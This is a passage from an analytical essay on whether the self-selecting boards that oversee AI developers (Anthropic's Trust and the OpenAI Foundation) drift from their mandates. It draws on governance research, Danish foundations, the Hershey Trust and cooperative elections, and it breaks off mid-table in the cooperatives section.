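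The claims had time limits of two to three years. OpenAI's lawyers argued that Musk had known about and supported plans for a for-profit subsidiary, and objected only after OpenAI became a strong competitor to his company, xAI. They also argued that he had placed no restrictions on his donations. The verdict was based on timing, so it did not settle whether OpenAI had broken its promises.

Time limits on lawsuits are an obstacle when an organisation changes gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may have little harm to show, while one who waits until the change is obvious may be too late. Few donors could afford, as Musk could, a three-week trial against a company valued at $852 billion. His rivalry with OpenAI gave him a reason to sue but also made it easy for OpenAI's lawyers to question his motives.

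Damages would not have fixed the board either. Musk sought about $150 billion and planned to give any award to OpenAI's nonprofit, whose existing directors would then have controlled the money.

Directors usually learn of a problem before donors do. Under California law, directors of the state's public benefit nonprofits can sue over self-dealing or a breach of charitable trust by their colleagues (*Turner v. Victoria*, Guerrero, 2023). The state's supreme court held in that case that a director who loses their seat after suing can continue the lawsuit. Otherwise, the other directors on a self-selecting board could end a case by declining to re-elect the person who brought it. It is uncertain whether a director of OpenAI's Delaware nonprofit could rely on this California rule.

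## How does a board's membership move away from its mandate?

A board that fills every seat promptly can still drift from its mandate, because each new member helps choose the next one. This can happen without anyone planning it, as members favour people like themselves, managers suggest candidates, critics resign, and a board in trouble recruits people to handle its current problems. Over time, members may also reinterpret the mandate to suit their own strengths.

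### Members choose people like themselves

Board members mostly know people in their own fields and can assess them better than they can assess outsiders, so they pick familiar people partly out of prudence. A retired judge, for example, can tell a good lawyer from a mediocre one but may be unable to tell which of two machine learning researchers is sounder.

Westphal and Zajac (1995), in *Who Shall Govern?*, followed 413 of the largest American companies from 1986 to 1991 and compared the demographic traits of new directors with those of the chief executive and the existing directors. New directors tended to resemble whichever side had more power. Boards that were more like their chief executives also tended to give them more generous pay.

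The finding about powerful boards matters most for AI oversight. A board made independent of management may stop choosing members who resemble the chief executive, but it may then choose members who resemble those it already has. The study measured demographic similarity, though, so it is only indirect evidence about how boards lose a field of expertise.

### Managers help choose their overseers

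Shivdasani and Yermack (1999), in *CEO Involvement in the Selection of New Board Members*, studied American companies in the mid-1990s. Companies that had the chief executive on the committee that nominates directors, or had no such committee, appointed fewer independent directors and more outsiders with conflicts of interest. Share prices also reacted less favourably to their independent appointments, which suggests that investors doubted the newcomers' independence. In an earlier version of the paper, Shivdasani and Yermack also found that these independent directors were more likely to sit on many other boards, so they probably had less time for the new role.

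After 2002 the main American stock exchanges adopted rules that reduced chief executives' influence over nominations. Anthropic is exempt from some of them, so Daniela Amodei can sit on its nominating committee. Anthropic said in July 2026 that the trustees choose new colleagues "in consultation with the company". Frazier told Stokel-Walker that the founders' role in choosing the original trustees could help preserve the mission or raise questions about the trustees' independence. At OpenAI, Altman discussed possible directors with Microsoft's leaders in 2023 while negotiating his return.

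*Co-opted Boards* (Coles, Daniel and Naveen, 2014) offers the most detailed evidence on what happens after such appointments. In the paper, a "co-opted" director is one who joined the board after the chief executive took office. The data include nearly 19,000 annual observations of companies in the S&P 1500, an index of American companies of all sizes, from 1996 to 2010. On average, 69% of directors were independent by the usual definition, but 47% were co-opted.

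Boards are more likely to dismiss a chief executive after poor share returns. The table gives the estimated strength of that link, with higher numbers meaning a stronger link.

| Share of directors who joined after the chief executive | Strength of the link |
|---|---|
| 47% (the average) | 1.33 |
| 79% (one standard deviation higher) | 0.48 |
| 100% | 0.09 |

A one-standard-deviation rise in co-option weakened the link by almost two thirds. Chief executives with more co-opted boards were also paid more. The usual measure of independence had no significant effect on dismissals, but independent directors who had joined before the chief executive seemed to monitor more closely.

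These results have some weaknesses. The study counts a departure as forced if the chief executive was under 60, which is crude, and the estimates in the table are based on about 2,150 observations. Successful chief executives may also stay long enough for most of their board to be replaced. Coles and colleagues therefore adjusted for length of service and examined companies that had to add independent directors under the 2002 rules. The results mostly held up, which makes it more likely that co-option itself weakens monitoring.

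Later researchers have extended the idea to other decisions. *Not clawing the hand that feeds you* finds that co-opted boards are less likely to adopt clawbacks, rules that let a company take back executives' pay. The association is stronger when a co-opted director sits on the pay committee. CLS Blue Sky Blog's *How Co-Opted Boards Lead to Anti-Takeover Provisions* (2025) links co-opted boards to takeover defences and reports that co-opted directors have become more common since 2002. By contrast, *The bright side of co‐opted boards* associates them with more innovation, because managers worry less about losing their jobs if a risky project fails. Shareholders may welcome that job security, but at an AI developer it could also protect managers who take risks with public safety.

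At OpenAI in November 2023, only one of Altman's five fellow directors, Toner, had joined after he became chief executive. Now nine of his ten fellow directors have, all except D'Angelo. This measure of co-option ignores who picked each director, and the outgoing directors of 2023 had a say in the first replacements. Still, in the companies that Coles and colleagues studied, boards like OpenAI's current one were much less likely to dismiss the chief executive for poor performance. The measure is of little use for Anthropic, where Dario Amodei has been chief executive from the start, so every outside director counts as co-opted.

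These studies cover boards elected by shareholders, but such boards are more like self-selecting ones than the law suggests. According to Coles and colleagues, shareholders almost always elect the candidates put before them, and the chief executive at least approves the list. The main exception is when dissatisfied investors propose their own candidates. Self-selecting boards don't face that threat, so they may drift further. But Anthropic's trustees own no shares and do not sit on a board with the company's chief executive, which should make them harder to capture. The studies are therefore better evidence of the direction of drift than of its size.

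### Critics leave, and crises bring in replacements

A member who keeps losing votes has less reason to stay, and if the critics leave first, the members who were content choose their successors. Three of the four directors who dismissed Altman left within days of his return. Because Anthropic's trustees serve one-year terms, they could also drop a critic without explanation, though no public evidence suggests that they have. Specialists may also leave early because of conflicts of interest, as Christiano did.

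Boards also tend to recruit for the problem they currently face. After the 2023 crisis, Greg Lau, a board adviser, told MacLellan that Summers and Taylor would "bring a sense of order". When OpenAI was moving towards a sale of shares in 2026, it appointed the heads of two banks. Anthropic linked Fontaine's appointment to AI's growing importance for geopolitics, and Bernanke's to AI's effects on the economy. These are sensible reasons, but members chosen for one problem usually stay after it has passed and help choose their successors.

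### The mandate acquires a new meaning

Board members can change what a mandate means in practice without changing its wording, as an exchange at the 2026 trial over OpenAI shows. David Schizer, a nonprofit expert hired by Musk's lawyers, testified that OpenAI's nonprofit had given up significant value in its 2023 deal with Microsoft and in the 2025 reorganisation without properly assessing what it received in return. He was relying on facts that Musk's lawyers asked him to assume. According to The Mendocino Voice, OpenAI's lawyer pointed out that the nonprofit's stake was worth about $200 billion and asked whether it lacked the money for any part of its mission.

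Schizer answered that it could have had more. The question treats money as the main limit on the mission, which would come naturally to a board of financiers. Safety researchers might instead have asked whether the nonprofit could still stop a dangerous product. Both questions fit a mandate to make AI benefit humanity, so which one the board asks may depend on its members' backgrounds.

Outsiders may not notice the change until the mandate becomes expensive to follow. Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that the real test for Anthropic will come "if and when the question of public benefit becomes costly".

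### How three reasonable choices can remove a whole field

Suppose a five-seat board oversees an AI developer. It starts with three AI safety researchers, a former diplomat and the head of a charity.

| Who leaves | The board's main worry at the time | Who joins | Safety researchers left |
|---|---|---|---|
| A researcher who takes a government job | New export controls | A former defence official | 2 |
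| A researcher whose laboratory accepts a rival's money | Job losses caused by AI | A labour economist | 1 |
| The last researcher, whose term has ended | A lawsuit over the company's products | A retired judge | 0 |

All three newcomers are well qualified, and the board could defend every choice. But the board no longer has anyone who can judge a technical safety argument without help, or who knows the field well enough to suggest a good candidate for the next vacancy.

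In a simple model of a five-member board with three researchers, members leave one at a time at random, and the four who remain recruit someone from the field of a randomly chosen remaining member. The first to leave is a researcher with probability 3/5, and the replacement then comes from another field with probability 2/4, so the chance of losing a researcher at the first replacement is 30%. If the board loses a researcher each time, the chance of losing another is 30% at the second replacement and 20% at the third. The chance of losing all three in a row is therefore 0.3 × 0.3 × 0.2, or 1.8%.

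Suppose that the researchers are always the ones who leave, because of their conflicts of interest. The chance of replacing them with someone from another field rises from 50% to 75% to 100% because the members have fewer researchers to copy each time, even though they are no more biased against researchers than before. The probability that the board has lost all three researchers after three departures is therefore 37.5%.

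If members leave at random, the board is as likely to gain a researcher as to lose one at each replacement. It will still end up with either all researchers or none, after about twelve replacements on average. The chance of ending with none is 40%, the same as the share of seats that non-researchers held at the start. At the pace of Anthropic's Trust, which has made four appointments in 39 months, twelve replacements would take almost ten years.

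In the model, a board that loses its last researcher never gains another, because no researcher is left to copy. Real boards can search outside their own circles, but they have to do so deliberately.

### Drift or healthy renewal?

To tell drift from renewal, an assessor can check the members' expertise and independence, and the board's recorded decisions, against the written mandate.

The assessor should list the fields the mandate calls for before looking at the members' names, because almost any group of distinguished people can look suitable afterwards. The assessor then counts each member once, under the field of their main career. To judge independence, the assessor looks at members' shares, jobs and business ties, including any job a member later takes at the company. The most useful decisions to examine are those where the mandate conflicted with the company's interests.

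If a board lacks expertise in one field during a single vacancy, that is weak evidence of drift. If the field is still missing after two or more further appointments, the gap begins to look deliberate. The case for drift is strong when a gap in expertise or independence lasts and the board's decisions also neglect the mandate. If its decisions still protect the mandate, the change in membership is probably renewal. If the board has made few visible decisions, outsiders can show a change in its membership but not in its purpose.

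### Anthropic's Trust

The test is easier to apply to the Trust than to most boards because Anthropic's prospectus lists the fields: AI safety, national security, public policy and social enterprise.

| Main background | November 2023 | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | Christiano | | |
| National security | Matheny | | Fontaine |
| Public policy, law or economics | | | Bernanke |
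| Charity or social enterprise | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Bahl, Robinson, Shah | Shah |
| Other science | | | Stubbs |
| Empty seats | 0 | 2 | 1 |

The Trust covers more of the listed fields than it did in January 2025, when all three trustees came from charities. But it has had no specialist in AI safety since Christiano left more than two and a half years ago. When Bernanke joined, Anthropic described the trustees' collective experience as "global health, national security, law, policy, and economics", a list that omits AI safety.

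Some of these classifications are debatable. Kahn notes that Stubbs, an astrophysicist, also belongs to JASON, a group of scientists who advise the American government on defence and technology. Zach Stein-Perlman of AI Lab Watch counted Matheny as a second safety expert, and worried that the Trust was also choosing company directors from outside the field.

Mowshowitz wrote in October 2026 that the Trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body". On this reading, governance generalists have replaced the safety specialists, and the trustees may not recognise a technical danger that the company's managers play down. Mowshowitz also thought the prospectus understated the danger of AI and Anthropic's willingness to make real sacrifices for safety.

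Defenders can reply that AI safety is only one of the four fields, and that the Trust's job is to elect directors and advise, which it can do without evaluating models itself. Daniela Amodei argued that AI may affect the economy more than any other technology in modern history, and that Bernanke's judgement would help the company anticipate those effects. As a former central banker, Bernanke has also run an institution that has to resist short-term pressure. These are good reasons to include an economist, but they do not explain why four appointments in a row went to people outside AI safety.

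Chance might explain why four appointments in a row missed AI safety. If each were equally likely to come from any of the four listed fields, the probability of this would be 0.75⁴, or 32%. But a body trying to cover every field would not choose at random, and would probably have looked for a safety specialist first. The empty fifth seat gives the trustees an easy opportunity to appoint one.

The evidence on the trustees' independence is mixed. Anthropic pays them only for their time, but Cuéllar went straight from the Trust to a senior job at the company. Stubbs had a weaker connection: as Harvard's adviser on AI, he helped its largest faculty get access to leading models, including Claude, according to The Harvard Crimson's *Former Harvard AI Adviser Joins Anthropic Oversight Trust Weeks After Stepping Down* (2026). This suggests that new trustees may come from circles that already know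 the company, although advising a customer is not a financial stake.

The Trust's clearest recorded decisions are its choices of directors, and none of the directors it has chosen has been a specialist in AI safety. KSL reports that two of them, Narasimhan and Liddell, make up the company board's safety and risk committee. Narasimhan is a physician who runs the drug company Novartis, and Liddell is a former White House official with a background in finance. Anthropic stresses that Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines. That experience of getting risky products through strict regulation is relevant to AI, although drug regulators can rely on tests established over decades, and AI developers cannot.

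The Trust therefore has a lasting gap in the first field on Anthropic's list. The gap is a warning sign of drift, but the public record contains no decision in which the trustees clearly put the company's interests ahead of the mandate.

### The OpenAI Foundation

OpenAI's mandate does not list any fields of expertise, so an assessor has to infer which ones the board needs. Technical knowledge of AI safety must be one of them, since the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model.

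| Main background | November 2023, before the firing | January 2025 | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety or AI policy | Toner | Kolter | Christiano, Kolter |
| National security | | Nakasone | Nakasone |
| Law or economics | | Seligman, Summers | Seligman |
| Charity or health | | Desmond-Hellmann | Desmond-Hellmann |
| Business or finance | D'Angelo, McCauley | D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Simo, Taylor | D'Angelo, Ogunlesi, Taylor, Vélez, Vince |
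| OpenAI's own managers | Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | Altman | Altman |

By this count, specialists in AI safety or policy held one of six seats before the firing and hold two of eleven now, almost the same share. The count may understate the change, because Sutskever co-led OpenAI's research on controlling future AI systems, and McCauley had worked in AI education. If both count as specialists, the share fell from half to less than a fifth. Rosie Campbell's testimony that the new directors lacked "the same kind of safety experience" fits this broader count better.

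The board has become more independent of management in one respect, since the share of its members who are OpenAI managers has fallen from half to one in eleven. The share from business and finance has risen from a third to nearly half. Most directors also still sit on the company's board.

OpenAI's decisions are also mixed evidence of whether its board moved away from its mandate. Campbell testified that in 2024 the company disbanded two teams, one preparing for the risks of highly capable AI and the other working to keep such systems under human control. Management may have made those decisions without the board. But in 2025 the Foundation accepted the attorneys general's conditions, which strengthened its safety committee.

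Christiano's appointment to OpenAI's board in September 2026 is the best evidence against a one-way trend. The directors added a researcher who sees a meaningful risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI in the very near term. If they only chose people like themselves, they would probably have picked another executive. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) also wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce that risk to an acceptable level. He said that joining was neither an endorsement nor a criticism of OpenAI's safety practices.

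The OpenAI Foundation said that its governance was stronger with "people prepared to challenge prevailing assumptions", and gave one director a seat on the safety committee. He could have considerable influence there, even though he is only one of eleven directors.

Outside pressure may have helped to bring in a specialist whom the directors would not otherwise have looked for. The Foundation said in its announcement that the appointment builds on the structure it adopted during the attorneys general's reviews. Anthropic's trustees have had no comparable pressure from a regulator and have yet to replace the same man.

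## What does the record of charities and foundations show?

Self-selecting boards do not usually fail. In Denmark, they have controlled some of the country's largest companies for decades, and those companies earn about as much as others. Ordinary charities have a worse record, since many of their boards provide little oversight. The Hershey Trust in Pennsylvania, which controls the chocolate company, had to promise the same term limit twice.

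### How active are charity boards?

*Nonprofit Governance in the United States* (Ostrower, 2007) reports a 2005 survey of the chief executives of American charities by the Urban Institute, a research organisation. The institute asked them how active their boards were in eleven roles, such as planning and financial oversight, and received 5,115 replies, a response rate of 41%.

Only 52% of the chief executives called their boards very active in financial oversight, and 32% called them very active in monitoring programmes. At 26% of the charities, the board did not check at least every two years whether the organisation was accomplishing its mission, so it could drift a long way from that mission without noticing.

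The table lists some features associated with more or less active boards, after adjusting for other differences such as a charity's size, age and funding.

| Feature | Boards with this feature were |
|---|---|
| Friendship with a current member counts in recruiting | Less active in 10 of 11 roles |
| Willingness to give time counts in recruiting | More active in 10 of 11 roles |
| Knowledge of the charity's field counts in recruiting | More active in 7 of 11 roles |
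| The organisation's members elect at least one director | More active in 8 of 11 roles |
| The chief executive has a vote on the board | Less active in 4 of 11 roles |

Ostrower's result on friendship is a fairly narrow warning to self-selecting boards. It concerns boards that treat friendship or acquaintance as a reason to pick someone. A board can still look for candidates through its members' contacts and choose among them on merit. The link remained after the analysis took into account difficulty in recruiting, which 70% of the charities reported, so a shortage of other candidates does not seem to fully explain it.

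The result on elections comes closest to comparing self-selecting boards with elected ones, and it favours elections. But the elected group included any charity whose members chose even one director, so some boards in that group mostly selected themselves. Charities with voting members may also attract people who would keep a board active even without elections.

Paying board members did not seem to help much. Only 2% of the charities paid them. Those members came to more meetings, but their boards were no more active in overseeing finances or evaluating the chief executive.

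All these answers came from chief executives, who may flatter their own organisations. A board can also be active without showing good judgement. OpenAI's directors, for example, were very active in the week they dismissed Altman. Ostrower (2014) returned to the same survey in *Boards as an Accountability Mechanism* and found good reason to worry about boards, but noted that nobody had proposed a better way to hold nonprofits accountable.

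### Danish foundations that own companies

Few charities control a large business, so a closer match for the bodies that oversee OpenAI and Anthropic is Denmark's "industrial foundations", which are nonprofits with a controlling stake in a company. Founders usually set one up near the end of their careers instead of selling the company or leaving it to their children. Most foundation boards choose their own successors, though some reserve seats for employees, the founder's family or people named by an outside body. Industrial foundations control a quarter of Denmark's 100 largest companies, including the shipping company Maersk and the drug maker Novo Nordisk (Hansmann and Thomsen, 2018, *The Governance of Foundation-Owned Firms*).

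Between 1982 and 2008, foundation-owned companies earned about the same return on equity as family firms and companies with many small shareholders, and their earnings varied less. Under standard economic theory, they should perform badly, because the foundations' directors earn a fixed fee, about $13,000 a year on average, and rarely if ever own shares in the company. Shareholders also cannot vote the directors out, and no one can buy the company without the directors' consent.

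This comparison may make foundation-owned companies look better than they are. Foreign buyers often acquire the most profitable of the other companies, which then leave the Danish stock exchange and drop out of the data. Foundations also find it hard to raise new capital, so they may make only their best investments and pass up others that would have been profitable too. Smaller foundation-owned companies tend to be less profitable than their rivals, while larger ones tend to be more profitable.

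Foundation-owned companies also last longer. *Industrial foundations as long-term owners* (Thomsen, Poulsen and colleagues, 2018) compared 394 of them with about 50,000 other Danish companies, using data from 2003 to 2012.

| | Foundation-owned | Other companies |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of surviving past age 40 | 30% | 10% |
| Share of those alive at age 30 that reach age 60 | 70% | 20% |
| Average share of assets financed by owners' capital | 52% | 42% |

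The survival figures at age 40 exaggerate the benefit of foundation ownership. A typical founder sets up the foundation about thirty years after starting the business, so companies that failed young never had the chance to become foundation-owned. Counting only companies that reached age 30 avoids most of this problem, and the survival gap is still wide. But founders may be more likely to create foundations for companies that were already sound. The study also counts some mergers as failures to survive, even if the business did well.

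Foundation-owned companies were not significantly less likely than family firms to close or merge in a given year. This suggests that their longevity may be due more to having a committed owner than to how the board chooses its members.

The foundations do not seem to have been complacent owners. Managers of foundation-owned companies were more likely to leave after a loss than managers of family firms, perhaps because families find it hard to dismiss relatives.

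### Keeping a distance from the company

Some foundations do much better than others. *Managerial Distance and Virtual Ownership*, a study of 113 Danish companies, explains this by "managerial distance", the extent to which a foundation has an identity of its own, separate from the company's. Hansmann and Thomsen later used a similar measure, an index that gives a foundation one point for each of these features:

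- No more than two of its directors sit on the company's board.
- Outside investors own some of the company, and their shares are not publicly traded.
- Some of the company's shares trade on the stock exchange.
- The foundation owns more than one company.
- The foundation and the company have different addresses.
- The foundation's charter sets out a general charitable purpose.

The highest possible score is five, because a company's outside shares cannot count as both private and publicly traded. Distance is supposed to make a foundation's directors think like owners, because they have fewer personal ties to the managers and can compare the results with a share price or a second company.

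Among 110 companies between 2003 and 2008, each extra point was associated with a return on assets 1.1 percentage points higher, a large difference given the average return of 5%. Companies that shared at most two directors with their foundation earned 6.4%, while those that shared more earned 3.8%. Companies were most profitable when they shared one or two directors with their foundation, whose board typically had six members. Those that shared none did worse than average, perhaps because their foundations knew too little about the company, but only 7% of foundations had no shared directors.

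This is a correlation, and distance may not cause the higher profits. A profitable company can more easily list its shares, buy a second business or pay for a separate office, all of which raise the score. To check for this, Hansmann and Thomsen calculated 1998 scores for 84 of the companies. Those scores predicted profits from 2003 to 2008, but high profits in 1998 did not predict high scores later. This makes it less likely that profits raised the scores, although a single year's profits are a noisy measure.

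A third factor could explain the link, such as a capable founder who built a strong company and also designed a good foundation. When the researchers compared each company only with itself over time, the link disappeared. But the scores hardly changed during those years, so that comparison was unlikely to detect an effect.

Some evidence suggests that distance might work by making it easier for a foundation to part with a weak manager. With each extra point on the index, the odds that a company replaced its chief executive in a given year rose by a factor of 1.6, and the link seemed stronger when profits were low.

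The OpenAI Foundation shares nine directors with the company, so it would not get the point for separate boards. Anthropic's Trust resembles the Danish foundations that share no directors with their companies, though its right to request information may make up for some of what the trustees miss by not attending board meetings.

However, the Danish index predicts profit, which the AI overseers may have to sacrifice to fulfill their mandates. There is less evidence on how foundation ownership affects other goals. IE University's *How Foundation Ownership Drives Sustainable Success* describes a study of companies in 28 countries that found foundation-owned firms scored about eight percentage points higher than conventional ones on environmental, social and governance ratings. These ratings often reward stated policies as well as conduct, so they only roughly indicate whether a company would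 give up profit for the public good.

### When distance was missing

Denmark's savings banks did much worse than its industrial companies. A 1988 law let cooperative savings banks become listed companies controlled by foundations. The rules required more than half of each foundation's directors to sit on the bank's board as well. Of the 17 banks that converted, only six survived to 2009. Some failed in the 2008 financial crisis after taking excessive risks, and observers partly blamed poor monitoring by the foundations. Parliament dropped the overlap requirement in 2011.

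The overlap may not have been the main problem. Hansmann and Thomsen point out that these banks had long been mediocre businesses and had no admired founder whose wishes the directors might have felt bound to honour. Still, the directors who should have restrained the banks were largely the same people who ran the banks' boards.

Danish foundations also have a public supervisor, so their good record is not evidence of how self-selecting boards behave without outside supervision. The foundations must publish annual reports and send the authorities audited accounts that disclose any deal involving a conflict of interest. The supervisor enforces each foundation's charter but cannot intervene in business decisions. It can replace directors only for gross violations, and Hansmann and Thomsen knew of just one recent case in which it had done so. The power may still deter misconduct.

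### The Hershey Trust

The Hershey Trust, the best-known American foundation of this kind, has had a rougher history. The chocolate maker Milton Hershey and his wife Catherine created it in 1909 to run a school for disadvantaged children. By 2016 the trust had about $12 billion and the school had about 2,000 pupils. *Hershey Trust agrees to changes amid allegations of corruption* (DuVall, 2016) reports that the trust owned 30% of the Hershey Company and held 81% of its votes. The same people serve on two boards, one for the trust's finances and one for the school, and elect their own new members.

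In July 2002 the Hershey trustees announced that they wanted to sell their controlling stake and invest the money more widely. The share price jumped from $62.50 to $78.30 (Klick and Sitkoff, *Agency Costs, Charitable Trusts, and Corporate Control*, 2008). Pennsylvania's attorney general, Mike Fisher, who was running for governor, argued that a sale would hurt the local community. He asked the state's Orphans' Court, which oversees charitable trusts, to block the sale (The Chronicle of Philanthropy, *Battle Between Hershey Trust and Pennsylvania Turns Bitter*, 2002). Soon after he won a preliminary injunction, the trustees abandoned the sale and the share price fell to $65.

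Klick and Sitkoff used these price movements to estimate what the trust's control cost. After adjusting for other influences on the price, they found that the shares rose by more than 25% on news of the sale and fell by nearly 12% when the trustees cancelled it. They concluded that blocking the sale destroyed roughly $2.7 billion of shareholders' wealth. The trust itself lost about $850 million of that, according to Harvard Law School's *When Sweet Charity Became Bittersweet*.

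Hansmann and Thomsen object that this was one event at one company, and that Hershey's shares outperformed both its industry and the wider market over the four years around it. Both findings could be right, since a company can do well under one owner and still be worth more to another. Fisher was also worried about harm to the town, which share prices don't measure.

The trust's mandate was to educate poor children, and the trustees had a reasonable argument that more varied investments would serve it better. In this case, the outside enforcer, a politician running for election, may have been the one who put other interests ahead of the mandate.

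The trustees' conduct in other matters is harder to defend. The table traces the attorney general's attempts to reform the board.

| Year | Reform | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| 1994 | A limit of two five-year terms; a search for members with experience in education and child development | By 2016 three members had served for 13 to 15 years, and the board still lacked such experts |
| 2013 | An agreement after an inquiry into board pay and the purchase of a golf course with school money | The attorney general investigated whether the trust was complying |
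| 2016 | A ten-year limit, a cap on pay and the departure of five members | The board had nine seats to fill |

In May 2016 the Pennsylvania attorney general's office asked three Hershey Trust trustees who had served more than ten years to resign, according to The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Pa. Asks 3 Board Members to Resign From Hershey Trust* (2016). Two others left that year before the final agreement. One, a university president, said he had too many other duties, and the other gave no reason, Fortune (2016) reported.

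By then the trustees had spent more than $4 million on outside law firms in about a year, largely to investigate one another, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Critics assail Kane's latest attempt to reform the Hershey School board* (2016). One inquiry concerned a trustee's son, who had earned about $13,000 as an intern at a firm that managed some of the trust's money. The inquiry cost $650,000 and cleared the trustee.

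Under the July 2016 agreement, members may serve for ten years, or eleven in exceptional cases. Before electing anyone, the board must give the attorney general 30 days' notice and disclose the candidate's ties to current members. No more than three trustees may sit on the Hershey Company's board at once, which is consistent with the Danish finding about overlap. FOX43's *Office of Attorney General reaches agreement with Hershey Trust Company* (2016) lists these terms of the agreement.

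Five of the nine members had to leave by the end of 2017, and the board was to grow to 13, so newcomers would outnumber the remaining members nine to four. But the board would still elect its own members. The published terms gave the attorney general time to look into a candidate but no power to veto one.

Critics doubted that the agreement would work. Joseph Berning, a former pupil who had pressed for reform since the 1990s, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that it was "riddled with loopholes", such as a promise to use only "best efforts" to keep 13 members. Attorney General Kathleen Kane, who was responsible for enforcement, could not sign the agreement because her law licence was suspended while she awaited a criminal trial. She was later convicted and resigned, according to Nonprofit Issues' *PA OAG Reaches New Agreement With Trustees of Hershey School*.

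Hershey's trustees tended to stay too long, whereas trustees of Anthropic's Trust have tended to leave too soon. Pay probably explains part of the difference, because it gave Hershey's trustees a reason to stay. They could earn extra by joining the boards of companies the trust controlled, and one of them, James Nevels, received $2.4 million over four years. Even under the 2016 agreement, the standard fee is $110,000 a year, more than eight times the Danish average.

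### A foundation that has lasted since 1882

The Carlsberg Foundation has controlled the Danish brewer Carlsberg for 144 years, and the company has grown into one of the world's largest brewing groups. The foundation's rules differ from Hershey's in several ways.

| | Carlsberg Foundation | Hershey Trust since 2016 |
|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the members? | The Royal Danish Academy of Sciences | The sitting members, after notice to the attorney general |
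| What limits their pay? | A law against paying more than is normal for the work | A cap agreed with the attorney general |
| Who supervises them? | A public authority for foundations | The state attorney general and the Orphans' Court |

An outside body names Carlsberg's whole board, so Carlsberg is better evidence for foundation ownership than for self-selection. The Hershey Trust has also kept control of its company for about a century, so neither foundation's rules were necessary for keeping control. The differences in rules probably matter more for how board members behave. Hershey's trustees chose their own colleagues and could earn large fees, and the attorney general had to intervene again several times because earlier reforms did not last.

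### What carries over to AI developers

Danish foundations usually have a clearer mandate than the AI overseers. The charter of the Hempel Foundation, which Hansmann and Thomsen call typical, requires its directors to secure the company's future first and to support good causes with what is left. The directors can check fairly easily whether the company is surviving and profitable. OpenAI's mandate gives no such priority to the company's survival, as the dispute of November 2023 showed. The long lives of Danish companies therefore show that self-selecting boards can preserve a business, but not that they can judge when to put the public ahead of it.

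Hansmann and Thomsen suspect that Danish directors work hard partly because they see themselves as heirs to a successful founder. But the founders of the AI developers are still in charge, and a director who identifies with Altman or Amodei may be less willing to challenge him.

AI developers also change much faster than the companies in the Danish study, which had belonged to foundations for about forty years on average. Most of the foundation directors were near the end of their careers. Anthropic's Trust took a year and a half to replace Matheny. A brewery can probably manage for that long with an empty seat on the foundation that owns it, but an AI developer can release several new models in that time.

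The sums at stake are also far larger. The average company in the Danish study had assets of a little over $500 million, while OpenAI is worth hundreds of billions. The jobs that AI developers can offer their overseers are a greater temptation than the fees that caused trouble at Hershey.

Money also affects how independent overseers can be. Thomsen and colleagues caution that foundation ownership suits companies that can pay for much of their growth from their own profits. Such companies have little need to please investors. OpenAI and Anthropic rely on outside investors, so their overseers may have to consider whether holding back a product would make it harder to raise more money.

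The experience with enforcement seems easier to apply to AI developers. The Hershey Trust agreed to a term limit in 1994, and the attorney general was still trying to enforce it 22 years later. OpenAI could likewise fail to follow its 2025 agreements with California and Delaware unless officials keep checking. Anthropic's Trust has no such agreement for officials to enforce.

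## Do member elections work better? Evidence from cooperatives

A cooperative is a business owned by its members, usually customers or workers, who elect its board. Elections have helped less than one might hope. In large cooperatives few members vote, and the board often decides who may stand. The Co-operative Group, a British retailer, filled most of its board with ordinary members, who failed to prevent losses that nearly ruined it. When members of REI, an American outdoor equipment retailer, rejected all three of the board's candidates in 2025, the remaining directors filled the seats themselves.

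### How an election turns into self-selection

*Reconceptualizing member participation in cooperatives* (Pek, 2023) explains that members of small cooperatives often make important decisions together at a general meeting, while large cooperatives rely on representatives. Among millions of voters, a single vote hardly matters and learning about the candidates takes time, so most people don't bother. The table shows turnout in the Co-operative Group's local elections, using figures from the *Report of the Independent Governance Review* (Myners, 2014).

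| Year | Members | Sent ballot papers | Voted | Share of those sent papers | Share of all members |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 7.2 million | 3.5 million | 350,000 | 10% | 5% |
| 2012 | 7.6 million | 1.6 million | 220,000 | 14% | 3% |
| 2013 | 7.9 million | 2.8 million | 240,000 | 9% | 3% |

The Group sent ballot papers mainly to regular shoppers who had voted recently. In 2012 it sent far fewer, so turnout looked better even though fewer people voted. Turnout is also low at building societies, British lenders owned by their savers and borrowers. At Coventry Building Society, one of the larger ones, only 4.93% of eligible members voted in April 2026, according to its *AGM results* (2026).

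Boards can also limit the choice of candidates. Under REI's *Bylaws* (2022), only the board could nominate candidates. It could nominate two more than there were seats, or just one per seat, which left members able only to vote for a candidate or withhold their vote. The board's nominating committee also decided which biographical details to send to voters, and a member's proposal reached the ballot only if a third of the directors agreed.

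Some elections are contested, but incumbents and the board's own candidates tend to win. At Saskatoon Co-op in Canada, six people stood for three seats in May 2026. The three incumbents won with 57% to 69% of the vote, while the challengers received 19% to 32% (Saskatoon Co-op's *2026 AGM and Director Election Results*, 2026). At Nationwide, a building society, about 618,000 members voted that July. The board's ten candidates each received 96% or 97%, while the only candidate nominated by members received 12% (Nationwide's *AGM results*, 2026).

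Such results may mean that members are content, but they put little pressure on directors. In *The Co-op's mistake was to detach responsibility from power*, the economist John Kay recalls that millions of voters re-elected him to the board of the Halifax, then probably the world's largest mutual. He felt accountable mainly to his colleagues and his conscience, and felt much the same after the Halifax became a company with shareholders.

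Spear (2004), in *Governance in Democratic Member‐Based Organisations*, argues that managers can become powerful and entrenched even when a cooperative performs badly, unless something else restrains them. Cornforth (2004), in *The Governance of cooperatives and mutual associations*, argues that no single theory of boards captures the conflicting demands on cooperative directors. Low participation casts doubt on whether directors represent the members, and Cornforth also reports concern about whether lay directors can supervise senior managers. Higher turnout would help make boards more representative but could leave them no better at supervising managers.

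### The Co-operative Group's elected board

The Co-operative Group had three levels of elected bodies. Ordinary members could vote only at the lowest.

| Body | Elected members | Who voted | Experience a candidate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 48 area committees | About 600 in total | Members in the area | One year as a member |
| 7 regional boards | Drawn from the area committees | Area committee members | Two years on an area committee |
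| Group board | 15 of 21 seats | Area committee members | Two years on a regional board |

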